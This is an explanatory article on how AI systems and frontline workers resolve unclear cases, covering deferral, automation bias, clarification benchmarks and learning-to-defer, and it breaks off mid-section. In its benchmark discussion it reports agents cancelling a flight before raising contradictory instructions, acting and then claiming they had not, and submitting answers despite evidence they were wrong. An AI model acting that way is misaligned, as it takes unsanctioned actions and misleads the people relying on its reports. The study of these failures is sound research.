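# When an AI system and a frontline worker settle an unclear case together: questions, challenges and takeovers in real-time decisions

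## What it means for a system and a worker to talk through a case

In a real-time dialogue, an AI system and a frontline worker exchange questions, answers and warnings about a single case while its outcome is still open. A frontline worker handles cases as they arise, such as a nurse, a clerk, an ambulance dispatcher or a remote assistant who helps driverless cars from an office. The dialogue happens at the point of contact, the place and moment at which a decision affects the person or situation it concerns. The patient is already in the chair, or the car has already stopped in front of the roadworks, so an answer that comes an hour later is of no use.

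Some systems produce full sentences, while others present a few fixed questions or have only a blinking light and buttons for yes and no. Any of these systems can hold a dialogue with a worker, as long as the worker's response can change what happens in the case.

### Other ways of involving a person

A decision has a human in the loop when a person takes part in it before it takes effect. People who build machine-learning models also use the phrase for the human work that goes into training a model.

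A worker who labels training data might sort thousands of pairs of photographs into "same person" and "different people". Developers then train a model on those labels, which shape its later outputs, but nobody in the photographs is waiting for the result. An auditor checks a sample of last month's decisions for errors. She may get a wrongful refusal reversed, but by then the applicant has gone a month without the money.

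Approval in bulk is harder to separate from dialogue, because the person does act before the decision takes effect. Suppose a supervisor opens a list of forty recommendations and accepts them all with one click. She has formally approved each one, but she has received no questions about any particular applicant and has had no occasion to add what she knows about one of them. Dialogue requires that some information specific to the case pass between the two sides. The boundary is blurred in practice, because a clerk who receives cases one at a time but approves each in two seconds is still approving in bulk.

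### Who starts the exchange

Dialogue can run in three directions, depending on who opens it and what for.

The system may ask the worker a clarifying question to choose between interpretations of a case. For example, an emergency caller gives the address "Church Street", and the district has two streets of that name. The dispatch software shows both on a map and asks the dispatcher which one the caller means.

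A worker challenges the system when she disputes its output and asks for grounds, a check or a second opinion before deciding whether to follow it. For example, a benefits clerk sees that the software has marked an application as incomplete, asks which document is missing, and finds it in the file under another name. A challenge can end in agreement. If the clerk instead replaces the output with her own decision for that case, she overrides it.

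The system may also interrupt the worker with a warning. For example, when a nurse enters a prescription, the software might warn her that the patient's record lists an allergy to the drug. She didn't ask for the warning, and the system needs no information from her. Software in a group of Kenyan clinics gives clinicians similar warnings while they write up a visit.

A single case can include all of these. The nurse reads the allergy warning and asks where the entry came from. The software shows a note from the patient's childhood and asks whether the patient has taken the drug since.

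### Consulting a worker and handing over the case

When a system consults a worker, it gets a fact or advice from her but still makes the decision. The dispatch software that asks about Church Street, for example, then chooses the ambulance itself. When a system defers, it leaves the decision on a case to a person, so the dispatcher chooses the ambulance. A takeover goes further than deferral because the worker controls the task until it is finished or she hands it back, as when a dispatcher switches off automatic assignment during a flood and assigns every ambulance by hand.

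These arrangements make very different demands on the person. A dispatcher needs to know only one thing to say which Church Street the caller means. But she needs situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow) to run the board, and she may have to build it in seconds. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described how automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. An operator who has had little to do for hours is poorly prepared to take control at short notice.

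People also disagree about where advice ends and control begins. Waymo (2024) describes the remote assistance for its driverless taxis as consulting, in which the car may contact a person for information but remains in control throughout. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, holds that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and assistant together are acceptably safe. Part of the disagreement is about what control means. A system may have the formal power to reject a worker's answer, but if it acts on nearly every answer, the worker is in effect deciding those cases.

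Consultation and deferral both need a safe fallback, because the worker may be too busy to answer or her answer may be unusable. The fallback is what the system does if no usable answer comes in time, such as stopping the vehicle or holding the case open.

### Where the ideas come from

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the American aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. That definition allows for degrees, and the best-known scale has ten levels of automation for a single decision. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors.

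At level 1 the person does the whole job, then hands it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not perform. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person what it is going to do in time for them to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. It always reports what it did at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

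The scale is still useful for describing who selects an action, who must approve it and who is told about it. It has no separate level for a computer that could act but lacks a fact and asks for it. It also describes one decision at a time, whereas a system that can ask for help may settle one case alone and leave the next to a person.

Closer joint work does not always produce better results. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people and an automated system shared a dynamic control task in several ways. Performance was significantly worse when the two generated options together than when either did so alone. When the system selected among the options, operators had a lighter workload and better situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. A continuous control task is quite different from a conversation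 about one unclear case, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding a second party helps.

Two decades after the undersea work, researchers on computer interfaces studied what it had left out, the exchange between human and computer. Their term was mixed-initiative interaction. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a group of three short essays from 1999, describes this as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to contribute at the most appropriate time. Either side may therefore start an exchange. One early example was AIDE, a data exploration program that suggested what to do next and also responded to the user's guidance.

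Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, also from 1999, showed how a program could choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. His test system, LookOut, scanned each email a user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want a calendar appointment. Based on that estimate and the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment. The user could also start it by clicking an icon, or dismiss it with "not now". If the user did not respond, LookOut waited for a while and then withdrew the question. One of Horvitz's twelve principles, which still applies, is that a system should use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties but weigh this against the risk of bothering someone needlessly.

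LookOut's uncertainty was about what the user wanted, which the user knows best. A frontline worker usually gets harder questions, about the state of the world, and she can be wrong. A closer precedent comes from robotics, where Fong (2002) described "collaborative control", a model for driving robots remotely in which the human and robot use dialogue to exchange ideas, ask questions and resolve differences. The robot might send a camera image and ask, "Can I drive through?"

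Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, then watched eight volunteers drive such a robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour each, with a handheld computer as the control. The researchers set off some of the robot's questions on purpose, for example by feeding it false temperature readings. Dialogue helped the volunteers understand what problems the robot had met. It also went wrong in several ways:

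- Some volunteers put off answering while they steered through tight spaces, and some never noticed the blinking light that announced a question.
- The robot repeated its question about low battery power whenever the voltage fluctuated, and one volunteer began to ignore the light on the assumption that it was the same question again.
- Asked for a new temperature limit, two volunteers set it as high as they could so that the robot would not interrupt them again, while another raised it only a little.

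The volunteers could also ask the robot three questions, about its condition, its progress and its system status. Only one did so more than once, and several saw no need to. So although the design was meant for exchange in both directions, nearly all the questions came from the robot. A study of eight people in a laboratory cannot show how often this happens in a clinic or at a dispatch desk, and Fong and his co-authors chose their method to learn how people work with the robot, not to measure rates. But any of these failures could recur wherever a busy person shares a task with a system that asks questions.

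### A visitor at a counter

In an invented example, a public office hands out residence permits at a counter, and each visitor must show an identity document. A camera photographs the visitor's face, and the system scores how closely the image matches the photograph in the document. It can then accept the visitor, refuse him, or ask the clerk. Accepting an impostor gives a permit to the wrong person, while refusing the rightful holder denies him a permit he is entitled to.

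Most visitors look enough like their photographs, but one visitor's picture is nine years old, and he has since grown a beard and lost weight. His score falls between a clear match and a clear mismatch. Unlike the camera, the clerk can look at a second document, ask him to take off his glasses, or question him about his last application. If the system asks her whether his glasses are hiding part of his face and then runs the comparison again, it is consulting her. If it shows her both images and leaves the decision to her, it is deferring. If she does not answer in time, a reasonable safe fallback is to hold the case open and send the visitor to another desk, because a refusal would treat her silence as evidence against him.

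The clerk has to judge how much weight to give the system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow that output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. She shows it if she hands over the permit because the screen shows a match, even though the person in front of her is plainly someone else, or if she overlooks an expired document because no alert appeared. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan include decision biases among ten problems for people who supervise automated military systems, and the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight.

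The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. A clerk who rejected every output would be free of automation bias but would turn away a great many rightful holders. At the counter, she cannot look up whether the system is right. An observer can measure appropriate reliance only over cases whose true answers are known. Counting how often the clerk agrees with the system is not enough, because agreement with a wrong output counts the same as agreement with a right one.

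### The argument for dialogue

The case for letting the system and the clerk talk is that each may hold information that the other lacks, and that the decision will be better if it draws on both. Where the system opens the exchange, the argument rests on four premises:

1. The system asks about the right cases, those in which an answer could correct or prevent an error.
2. The worker knows something relevant that the system does not, or can find it out on the spot.
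3. The answer reaches the decision undistorted.
4. The worker has the time and the authority to act.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold. An impostor may look so much like the rightful holder that the system accepts him without asking the clerk, who knows the real holder by sight and would have stopped him. Or the system may ask when it should, but the clerk has only the same two images and is no better than the software at comparing strangers' faces. In a third case, she recognises the visitor and wants to report that he is the right man with a poor photograph, but the screen offers only "match" and "no match". She presses "no match" to describe the photograph, and the system refuses him. Finally, a clerk may have the right answer and a clear way to give it, but the rules let only a supervisor accept a visitor with a low score, and the supervisor is away while thirty people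 are waiting.

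## Kinds of ambiguity, and whether current models notice them

A system can ask about the right cases only if it notices which ones are unclear. It must also work out why a case is unclear, because the reason determines who can help. A visitor can supply a date he left off his form, but he cannot say what the office's rules mean.

### Six kinds of ambiguity

All six can occur at the residence permit counter:

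| Kind | Example | What would settle it | Who can supply that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The form has no date of entry | The date | The visitor |
| Instruction with several meanings | A passport must be "valid for three months", which could run from the application or from today | What the author of the instruction meant | The office that wrote it, or a clerk who knows its practice |
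| Contradictory information | The form and the passport give different dates of birth | Finding out which record is wrong | The visitor, or whoever issued the passport |
| Unclear evidence | A nine-year-old photograph gets a middling score | Better evidence, such as a second document | The clerk, who can ask to see one |
| Vague rule | The rule requires "an identity document", and the visitor has a picture of his passport on his phone | A decision on how far the rule extends | Someone with authority to interpret it |
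| Conflict of values or authority | Two offices have given opposite orders | A ruling on which order prevails | Someone with authority over both |

A case can look like one kind of ambiguity and turn out to be another. Suppose the form gives the visitor's date of birth as 03/05/1988 and his passport gives 5 March 1988. A system that reads the form as 3 May finds a contradiction and asks the clerk which date is wrong. Both dates are correct, because the visitor wrote the month first on the form. The system should have asked whether he wrote the day or the month first.

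Looking more closely at unclear evidence doesn't always help. If the visitor has an identical twin, the clerk can't identify him by comparing the two images, however long she looks. A fingerprint check or a question about his last application might settle who he is. She can help by obtaining new evidence, but asking her for a second opinion on the images would waste her time.

The best-known example of a vague rule comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles or roller skates, even to someone who knows every fact about them and the park. Hart argued that such a rule has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it.

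Whoever wrote the three-month rule probably had a starting date in mind, so the clerk can ring up and ask. The picture of a passport on a phone falls in the penumbra of the rule on identity documents, and whoever wrote that rule may never have thought about phones. If the clerk accepts the picture, she is making a decision that a colleague could reasonably make differently. A system that stored her answer as a fact would apply one clerk's judgement to every later visitor.

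A conflict of authority can occur even when everyone understands both instructions. For example, the ministry may have told the office to hold every case with a low score, while the head of the office has told staff to send nobody away without a permit. The clerk can report the conflict, but she may exceed her powers if she picks a side. A conflict of values can arise under a single authority. A stricter threshold for matching faces stops more impostors but also turns away more rightful holders. How to balance those two effects is a policy question that can't be settled by examining this visitor's face.

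### Ambiguity and chance

Some uncertainty remains no matter how many questions the system asks. Suppose the office can post the permit, and one letter in 200 goes missing. Nobody at the counter knows whether this letter will arrive, so the system can only weigh the odds.

You can't tell from a percentage whether asking a question would help. If 2% of visitors with a score like this one are impostors, that figure looks much like the rate of lost letters. But the man at the counter either is the rightful holder or isn't, and a second document may show which. A question can also improve the estimate without removing chance. The clerk may know that letters to the man's building often go astray, but this one may still arrive.

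Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty differently, into epistemic uncertainty, which a model could reduce by learning more, and aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) treats ambiguity as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. That fits the model's position, since more training doesn't change the fact that a sentence has two meanings. But the person who wrote the sentence can still remove the uncertainty by saying which meaning they intended, so designers should not take "aleatoric" to mean that asking is pointless.

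One common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. They may differ because the question is ambiguous or because the model doesn't know the answer, and only an ambiguous question calls for clarification. *From Answers to Interpretations* therefore argues for measuring the variety of interpretations directly.

### HiL-Bench: tasks with planted gaps

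An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents ask for help when they need it. They took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and planted three to five gaps in each, for a total of 1,131 gaps.

Missing information makes up 42% of the gaps. One request to count "quick pit stops", for example, gives no time limit. Another 36% are requests with several meanings, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

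The agent could question a simulated human, played by another language model that had a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targeted a gap, the simulated human gave the answer; otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". According to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the public leaderboard for the test, the researchers told every agent that a knowledgeable collaborator was available and that it should ask about anything it could not find out itself. They kept a task only if agents almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it once it had all the answers.

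To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues defined a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of the gaps that those questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

This formula is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, and four of them each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is (2 × 0.80 × 0.08) / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

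The results for the four main models were as follows. "Solved" means that the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved with the option to ask | Gaps found (recall) | Relevant questions (precision) | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
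| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

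These values come from the results table in the latest version of the paper. The paper's text and opening figure differ from the table in places. For example, the text gives the best results with the option to ask as 38% for database tasks and 12% for coding.

GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6, but only about a third were relevant.

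The number of tasks solved falls more steeply than the models' skill at finding gaps would suggest, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). Given three attempts, it would have about a 34% chance of finding all four at least once. That is close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on database tasks, where it found 61% of the gaps. In real work, finding only some of the gaps is often still useful. For example, a nurse may be glad that a system caught two of three problems with a prescription.

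Most gaps became apparent only as the agent worked. In a separate test on the database tasks, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the instructions and the option to ask questions, but no access to the database or the background documents. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the conflicting statements often appeared together in the instructions. A system that asks all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most of what it needs to know, though deciding when to interrupt a busy worker is a separate problem.

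The simulated human makes the test easier than real work in some ways. It is never busy, always has the answer, and never gives a wrong one that the agent would have to doubt. But it is also stricter than most people, because it rejects broad questions that a helpful colleague would try to answer and resolves at most one gap per question. The tasks are desk work with no patient or caller waiting. Every gap must also have a single exact answer, which rules out vague rules and most conflicts of values.

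Newer models have done better. In the paper's longer list of results, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the coding tasks and found 55% of their gaps, up from 1% and 27% for GPT-5.4. Across all tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 29% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27%. Small differences between models mean little, because Scale AI gives margins of about five percentage points for most scores and ranks four models with scores from 20% to 28% as joint leaders.

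These scores do not cover GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026. OpenAI, its developer, claims that Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI also says that if the user does not reply, Astra makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. HiL-Bench would be a fair test of the claim about asking questions.

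### Which kinds agents miss

Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent hesitates over a clear task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both for needless hesitation and for acting when the agent should not, using 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

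None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but held back on only 59.1% of those where they should have held back.

The pairs cover eight reasons for holding back. Models did best when they lacked a tool that the task required (67%) and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted (28%). In one example of conflicting evidence, the user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy. The file's own data gives its version as 2024, but the official register lists it as 2025. Models also did poorly on contradictory instructions (33%), completing 90% of the consistent versions but holding back on only 41% of the contradictory ones.

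One likely explanation is that a missing tool obstructs the agent, whereas it can continue with either of two conflicting records. If so, the dangerous cases at a counter are those in which the system can reach a decision without an error message. For example, a system will probably report that it cannot open a visitor's file, but if it finds two files with different dates of birth, it may use one of them.

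Models were no more careful when their actions had consequences. They correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only required a report. Some raised the problem only after acting. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the cases where they should have held back, models acted and then claimed that they had not.

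Software generated the tasks and their simulated environments, and each model attempted each task once. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged between 94% and 98% of them well designed. Like HiL-Bench, this benchmark has no category for a vague rule such as Hart's or for two authorities that disagree, so neither benchmark shows whether models would recognise those cases.

### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

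An agent that doesn't ask may not have recognised the ambiguity, or it may have recognised it and gone ahead anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these failures. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions from an existing collection, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who was the president?", for example, has no single answer without a year. In one test the models had to answer each question, and in another they had to judge whether it was ambiguous.

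Most models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but when asked for an answer, they nearly always gave one directly. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise more ambiguity than their answers reveal. The evidence for this is weaker than the two percentages suggest, because many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would correctly label all 575 ambiguous ones without being able to tell them from clear ones. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged models from asking clarifying questions. The ten models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also older than the generation in HiL-Bench.

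Su and Cardie's second finding matters more for frontline work. When they repeated the tests with relevant passages from Wikipedia, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages mainly made the models more likely to call a question clear, and did not help them recognise ambiguous ones. A case file could have the same effect on a system used at a counter if the file contains a plausible answer to the wrong reading of the case.

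Agents show signs of the same failure. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 could have asked a question but instead pursued the wrong goal or made up information. In eight, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. GPT-5.4 more often showed no sign of doubt. It once matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to a database column that, according to its own background material, did not exist. Telling the agent to act on its doubts would not have helped in that case.

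Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied coding agents that ran into a fault only an outsider could fix, such as a folder they had no permission to change. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent collected enough evidence to show that it needed help, but in 33.5% it carried on until it reached its 80-step limit. When the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a human, which also signalled that an unfinished task was acceptable, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The effect varied by model, and one of the eight models hardly used the tool.

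The 98.6% measures what was in the agent's record, not what the agent recognised. The same is true of a result from Liu and colleagues, who found that where the reason for holding back appeared only during the task, the information had already reached the agent in 74% of the failures. An agent can receive a warning without using it, just as a clerk can hold an expired passport without noticing the date.

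Still, the success of the handover tool suggests that some agents persist mainly because they have no acceptable way to stop. The option to ask helped agents in HiL-Bench much less. The faults in *Knowing When to Stop* produced refusals and error messages, while a planted gap in HiL-Bench usually produces no message. A button for requesting help therefore works well when the system has detected that it is stuck, but does little when it has made an assumption without detecting it.

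An agent can also act in an ambiguous case without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts responses to vague requests into those that ask a clarifying question, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no awareness of the problem. A stated assumption lets the worker correct the system without having to work out what it has done. For example, a clerk can object if the screen at the counter shows "Assuming the form gives the month first".

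### Asking too little and asking too much

Instructing a model to ask whenever something is unclear creates its own problems. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues measured them in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), using a simulated user who has one meaning in mind and reveals only what is needed to identify it. The user supplies a relevant detail if the model asks for it, corrects the model if it answers on a wrong assumption, and tells it to use its best judgement if it asks about something that does not matter.

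The researchers counted three faults: wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. An irrelevant question counts for less while much is still unresolved. For example, it counts as half a fault when there are two possible meanings and nothing is settled. The results below are GPT-5.4's average faults per conversation on a set of ambiguous factual questions.

| Instructions | Correct in the end | Length in turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations without these faults |
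|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask whenever something is ambiguous | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Detailed guidance on when to ask | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

By default, the model tended to assume rather than ask. When told to ask, it made about a third as many wrong assumptions, but the conversations became more than twice as long and full of repeated questions. In some of these, the model only asked the user to confirm what it had correctly understood, and in others it asked about ever finer parts of a point the user had already settled.

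The detailed guidance also gave the highest share of faultless conversations on database queries (44.8%) and on requests for charts (32.0%). The researchers wrote it after reviewing 600 conversations for recurring mistakes. Those conversations came from the same three collections that they used for testing, so the guidance might help less with other material.

Accuracy hardly changed across the three sets of instructions, partly because the simulated user corrects every wrong assumption and lets the model try again. In a real building, a visitor whom the system wrongly refuses may leave before anyone corrects the mistake. Where a first decision takes effect at once, the 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation matter more than the final score.

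*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a case in which more questions did improve accuracy. Agents that translate requests into database queries often stopped asking questions while parts of the request were still unclear. When researchers told an agent to ask a fixed number of questions before submitting its query, accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. Few clerks could answer ten questions with a queue at the counter, and whether a question is worth asking depends on more than accuracy.

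### Training models to ask

A model can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and receives rewards for good behaviour. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

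They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both types. Both versions found more gaps, asked more relevant questions and solved more tasks. Each also improved, though less, on the type of task it had not trained on. This suggests the model learned something general about when it lacks information, although 30 tasks is a small test and both types involve computer code.

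Leaving aside the points at the end, a question raises the average reward when its chance of hitting a gap is above 25%, because 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. Training a model this way will produce many questions that lead nowhere. A hospital that wanted fewer interruptions would need to set a higher penalty for those questions.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that simply telling a model to ask gave poor results. Models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to produce the missing information. So the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two separate rewards. One depends on whether the model asks about ambiguous requests and answers clear ones. The other depends on how useful the user's reply is, measured by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer according to a fixed reference model. A question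 gets a large reward if the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, and none if the probability stays the same. The trained model did better than the strongest competing method on three sets of questions.

In *CLEAT* (2026), another trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. Where unclear cases are rare, rates like these could produce many needless questions. Suppose 50 of an office's 1,000 cases are unclear, and a system asks for clarification on 86% of those and 15% of the clear ones. The clerk would receive about 43 useful questions and 143 needless ones.

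How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares several models in several harnesses. The rate of clarifying questions varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points. A clinic or permit office that buys a model based on its benchmark score should therefore test the complete product, with the screens and instructions its staff will use.

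## When a question to the worker is worth its cost

A needless question wastes the clerk's time and holds up the queue, but failing to ask a necessary one may let an impostor get a permit. A system can compare these losses if someone has put a number on each. The expected loss of an action is the sum of the losses from its possible mistakes, each multiplied by its probability. The system should ask when the expected loss of its best immediate action is greater than the loss from asking plus the expected loss that remains after the answer.

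### The rule at the counter

Suppose the office assigns a penalty of 100 to a wrong acceptance, 20 to a wrong refusal and 2 to asking the clerk a question. The clerk's answer decides the case, and she misjudges 10% of impostors and 10% of rightful holders. The system estimates an 85% probability that the visitor with the nine-year-old photograph is the person in it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
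|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15% × 100 | 15 |
| Refuse | 85% × 20 | 17 |
| Ask | 2 + 10% × (15 + 17) | 5.2 |

The sum in the last row covers both errors the clerk can make. The visitor has a 15% chance of being an impostor, and the clerk would accept one impostor in ten, which adds 1.5. He has an 85% chance of being the rightful holder, and she would refuse one holder in ten, which adds 1.7. With the 2 for the question, the total is 5.2, so the system should ask.

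The same calculation gives the whole range in which asking is best. If p is the probability of a match, the costs are:

- Accept: 100 × (1 − p)
- Refuse: 20 × p
- Ask: 2 + 0.1 × [100 × (1 − p) + 20 × p], which simplifies to 12 − 8p

The system should ask when p is between about 43% and 96%, refuse when p is lower, and accept when it is higher. Asking costs less than refusing when 12 − 8p < 20p, or p > 12/28, and less than accepting when 12 − 8p < 100 − 100p, or p < 88/92.

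A question saves the most when the estimated chance of a match is about 83%. At that point, accepting and refusing each cost 16.7 and asking costs 5.3, a saving of about 11. At 50%, where the system is least certain, refusing costs 10 and asking costs 8, a saving of only 2. The peak is above 50% because a wrong acceptance costs five times as much as a wrong refusal, so accepting and refusing cost the same only when the system is already fairly sure of a match.

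The range also depends on the weights the office gives to questions and errors. On a busy morning, the office might raise the weight of a question from 2 to 10, and asking would then be best only between 71% and 87%. If it kept the question at 2 but raised a wrong refusal to 60, the range would widen to between 19% and 92%. Setting these weights is a policy decision for the office.

The calculations above assume that the clerk is right nine times out of ten, but she may also find the hard cases hard. If she is wrong 40% of the time on faces like this one, the expected cost of asking is 2 + 40% × 32, or 14.8, barely less than the 15 for accepting at once. The range where asking is best shrinks to 81–85%.

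The clerk may also see that the system leans towards acceptance and agree with it. The office then accepts the visitor, as it would have without her, at an expected cost of 15, and the question adds 2. The total is 17, the same as the cost of refusing him outright.

### Chow's rule: a fixed price for passing on a case

Engineers building pattern-recognition machines faced a simpler version of this problem. Their machines could classify an item or decline to, which is called rejecting it. The more items a machine rejects, the fewer mistakes it makes on the rest. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for rejecting items and the general relation between the error rate and the reject rate.

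*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of Chow's rule, which is to reject an item when the expected loss from classifying it is at least the cost of rejecting it. If every error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the machine should classify an item only when its classification has more than an 80% chance of being correct.

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every rejection, whoever deals with the item afterwards. An office that had worked out the 5.2 above might adopt it as a flat cost for referring any visitor to the clerk. The system would then refer every visitor whose chance of being genuine is between 26% and 95%. For a visitor at 30%, refusal costs 6, so referral looks better at 5.2. But he is probably an impostor, and the clerk accepts one impostor in ten at a cost of 100 each. Referring him actually costs 9.6, which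 is more than refusing him.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty in Chow's rule with the likely error of the person who receives the case. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction itself, despite its low confidence. It should also pass on more of the cases that the doctor knows well, even when it is fairly confident. They proved that learning to defer reduces to Chow's rule when the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

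Their tests used real records and simulated decision-makers. One set of records concerned whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers trained a second model to play the judge, then reversed 30% of its predictions for younger defendants to make it unreliable about them. The system learned to defer to the judge more often on older defendants and less often on younger ones. The best combinations of model and judge were more accurate than either alone, even though the judge was less accurate overall than the model.

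The judge's useful knowledge was artificial, however. The researchers told it which defendants had gone on to commit a violent offence, which is part of the answer. The experiment shows that a system can learn where a decision-maker is reliable, but not whether real judges know anything comparable.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the system defers when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. A designer can add a cost for each question. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as a fixed amount plus a penalty if the expert is wrong, the same form as at the counter.

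To apply the rule, the system must estimate, before the person sees a case, how likely she is to be right about it. Mozannar and Sontag jointly train the classifier and the component that decides when to defer, using examples of the person's past decisions. The classifier can then specialize in cases that the person gets wrong.

They tested this on small photographs in ten categories, simulating the person by drawing from answers real people had given. The simulated person classified 95.2% of the photographs correctly overall, but only 91.0% of the cats. The table compares their method with a simpler one that trains two separate models, one to classify and one to predict when the person is right, and then uses the answer from the classifier or the person, whichever seems more likely to be right.

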